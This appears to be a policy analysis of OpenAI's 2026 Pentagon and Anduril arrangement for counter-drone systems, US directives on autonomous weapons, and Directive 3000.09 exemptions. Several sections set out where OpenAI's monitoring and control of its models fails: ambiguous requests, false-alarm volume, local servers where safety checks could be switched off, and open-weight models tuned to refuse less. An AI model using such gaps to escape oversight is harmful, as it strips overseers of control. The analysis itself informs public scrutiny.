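US policy now leaves less room for contract terms that restrict how a model is used. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). OpenAI could still sell a product that does only one job, just as a maker of jammers doesn't have to supply missiles. But if it sold the Pentagon a general model, a clause limiting that model to drone defence would conflict with the order.

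President Trump went further on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too, so it could affect OpenAI even if it supplied its models only through Anduril. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

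OpenAI's usage policy offers less protection than a contract because OpenAI can approve exceptions or rewrite the policy on its own, as it did in January 2024. The policy also may not cover customers who buy through another company, such as Microsoft. It is still useful because it is public, so employees and reporters can compare it with what OpenAI does.

### Monitoring how customers use a model

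OpenAI says running the models and classifiers itself lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon keeps to OpenAI's limits on classified work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of its competitor Anthropic, called the deal "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

Monitoring works best when a request reveals its purpose. A request to rank houses for a missile strike is easy to flag, but a request to identify an object flying at 60 metres a second looks the same whether the operator plans to shoot the object down, avoid it or trace it to its launch site. To tell these apart, OpenAI would need to know what the operator did next. That information would be in Lattice or in the weapon's records, which Anduril or the military would hold.

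The number of requests is another difficulty. Suppose 100 bases each ask the model about 1,000 tracks a day. If a classifier wrongly flags one request in 1,000, OpenAI's staff would have to examine about 100 false alarms a day to find any real violation.

OpenAI would also have to decide what happens when the classifier flags a request. Blocking the request during an attack could leave a crew without help if the classifier is wrong. Only recording it seems the better choice for drone defence, although OpenAI would then learn of misuse afterwards and couldn't prevent it. Recording would also fit the White House's policy better. The government might agree to some safety checks in advance, but the memorandum is meant to prevent a system from stopping in the middle of a raid.

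### Why cloud-only deployment is hard in the field

OpenAI can monitor a model this closely only while the model stays on OpenAI's servers. Its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon includes that condition, and the company argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an edge device. That argument is broadly right for a missile or drone that has to choose a target after losing contact with its operator.

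This argument is less convincing for a base, where the radar and launcher don't move and can share a network with a distant data centre. Software in the cloud could choose a target and send the launch order by cable. GPT-6.1 Sol took 5.7 seconds per decision in Ullah and colleagues' simulation, well within the 70 seconds a crew has to respond to a single drone detected at four kilometres. Cloud-only deployment therefore makes an autonomous weapon easier to monitor but does not rule one out.

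Counter-drone crews also have good reasons to want the model nearby. Bondar and Mande point out that jamming, terrain and distance can cut the link between a drone and its operator. They can also cut the link between a vehicle and a data centre. The US military is preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, according to War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy. An attacker could jam the network just before the drones arrive, leaving the crew without the model during the attack.

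OpenAI could leave the model in the cloud and accept that crews will sometimes have to work without it. This is tolerable if the model only writes summaries, because Lattice and its specialised programs would keep tracking the drones. A large base could instead run the model on its own server, with OpenAI's safety checks installed there too, and send the records to OpenAI whenever the connection returned. But anyone who controlled the server might be able to switch the checks off. Putting the model on vehicles would make it available in more places but leave OpenAI with very little control.

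OpenAI has already given up control over how its open-weight models are used. Anduril could make gpt-oss less likely to refuse requests and put it in an attack drone, and OpenAI couldn't monitor its use because the requests wouldn't pass through OpenAI. The White House memorandum directs agencies to adapt open-source AI as well as commercial products, which encourages the armed forces to use models like this. OpenAI's assurance that its technology would stay out of Anduril's other weapons can therefore cover only the models it still controls.

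### OpenAI staff on site

Under the 2026 agreement, OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government. They may notice when a unit that used to give the model reports about drones starts giving it reports about people. A classifier that examines one request at a time could miss that change.

But these employees can't be at every post at all times. OpenAI describes them as "in the loop", but this doesn't mean they approve each use. They would be most useful for examining records after an exercise or an attack. Secrecy limits this check too. An engineer who found a violation in classified work could tell the government and OpenAI managers with the right clearance, but not the public or most of the colleagues who asked for transparency in 2024.

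### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 applies regardless of what OpenAI and Anduril agreed. It requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level varies between systems, so a person might approve each shot, or a commander might decide in advance to switch on a defensive weapon in a particular place for a limited time.

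The directive also requires realistic testing, and technology that the relevant staff can understand and audit. A language model may be hard to reconcile with the second requirement. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes the directive's list of possible causes of failure, which includes jamming, decoys and poor communications. A counter-drone system may face all of these in one attack.

Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces can field them. The officials are two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. However, the directive exempts much of what a counter-drone system does:

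| Use | Who selects the target? | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An operator selects each drone to intercept | A person | Not required |
| Under supervision, software shoots down drones in a fast or massed attack on a staffed base | Software | Not required |
| Software jams a drone without causing lethal force | Software | Not required |
| Software selects and attacks people at a drone's launch site | Software | Required |

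These exemptions remove only the senior review. Exempt weapons must still pass tests and the Pentagon's usual approval process, and officials must document why each one qualifies. The exemption for massed attacks reflects how few seconds an operator has for each drone. It is unclear how often senior reviews take place. In March 2019 the Pentagon said no weapon had yet needed one, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

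The exemption for massed attacks covers "materiel targets", meaning equipment, but the wording leaves unclear whether that includes aircraft with people inside. OpenAI therefore can't rely on the exemption to enforce its own restriction to pilotless threats.

The Pentagon has also widened what it counts as defence. Its 2012 version of the exemption covered staffed bases and crewed craft. The 2023 version added weapons that protect a base from somewhere else, and weapons that protect drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone analyst, told Breaking Defense that protecting uncrewed vehicles in this way made it easier to develop an armed robot. The wording appears to let a supervised counter-drone interceptor support an attack by escorting attack drones to their target and shooting down any drones sent to stop them.

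Officials have sometimes described a stricter rule than the written one. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked in the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said policy required a person to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". In June 2026 a Pentagon official made a similar claim to NOTUS, which reported it in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Both officials may have been describing normal practice, but the armed forces could change that practice without rewriting the directive.

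### Rewriting the rules

The June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive. No revised version had been published by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

On 12 June Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards could lead US weapons to hit American or allied troops, and that an enemy might provoke such accidents deliberately so that host countries would restrict US bases. He also asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire caused by recommendations from AI decision-support software. Anduril had described a similar role for OpenAI's models.

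Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried about a revision. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he also supported a law to keep people central to decisions about force.

Hegseth has pushed officials to move faster on drone defence. His memo of 5 November tells them to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF-401, as Vincent reported. He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. A base that waits months for a jammer is in danger, but officials who have to account for every delay may approve equipment that needs more testing.

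On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

The US Senate Armed Services Committee voted in June to put the requirement for human judgment into law. According to Liang, its proposal would require that people be able to supervise and stop each weapon, and that there be a record of the data and logic behind the weapon's choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. The records the Senate committee wants could show whether a counter-drone system had fired at anything other than a drone, which OpenAI can't reliably learn from the requests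 its models receive.
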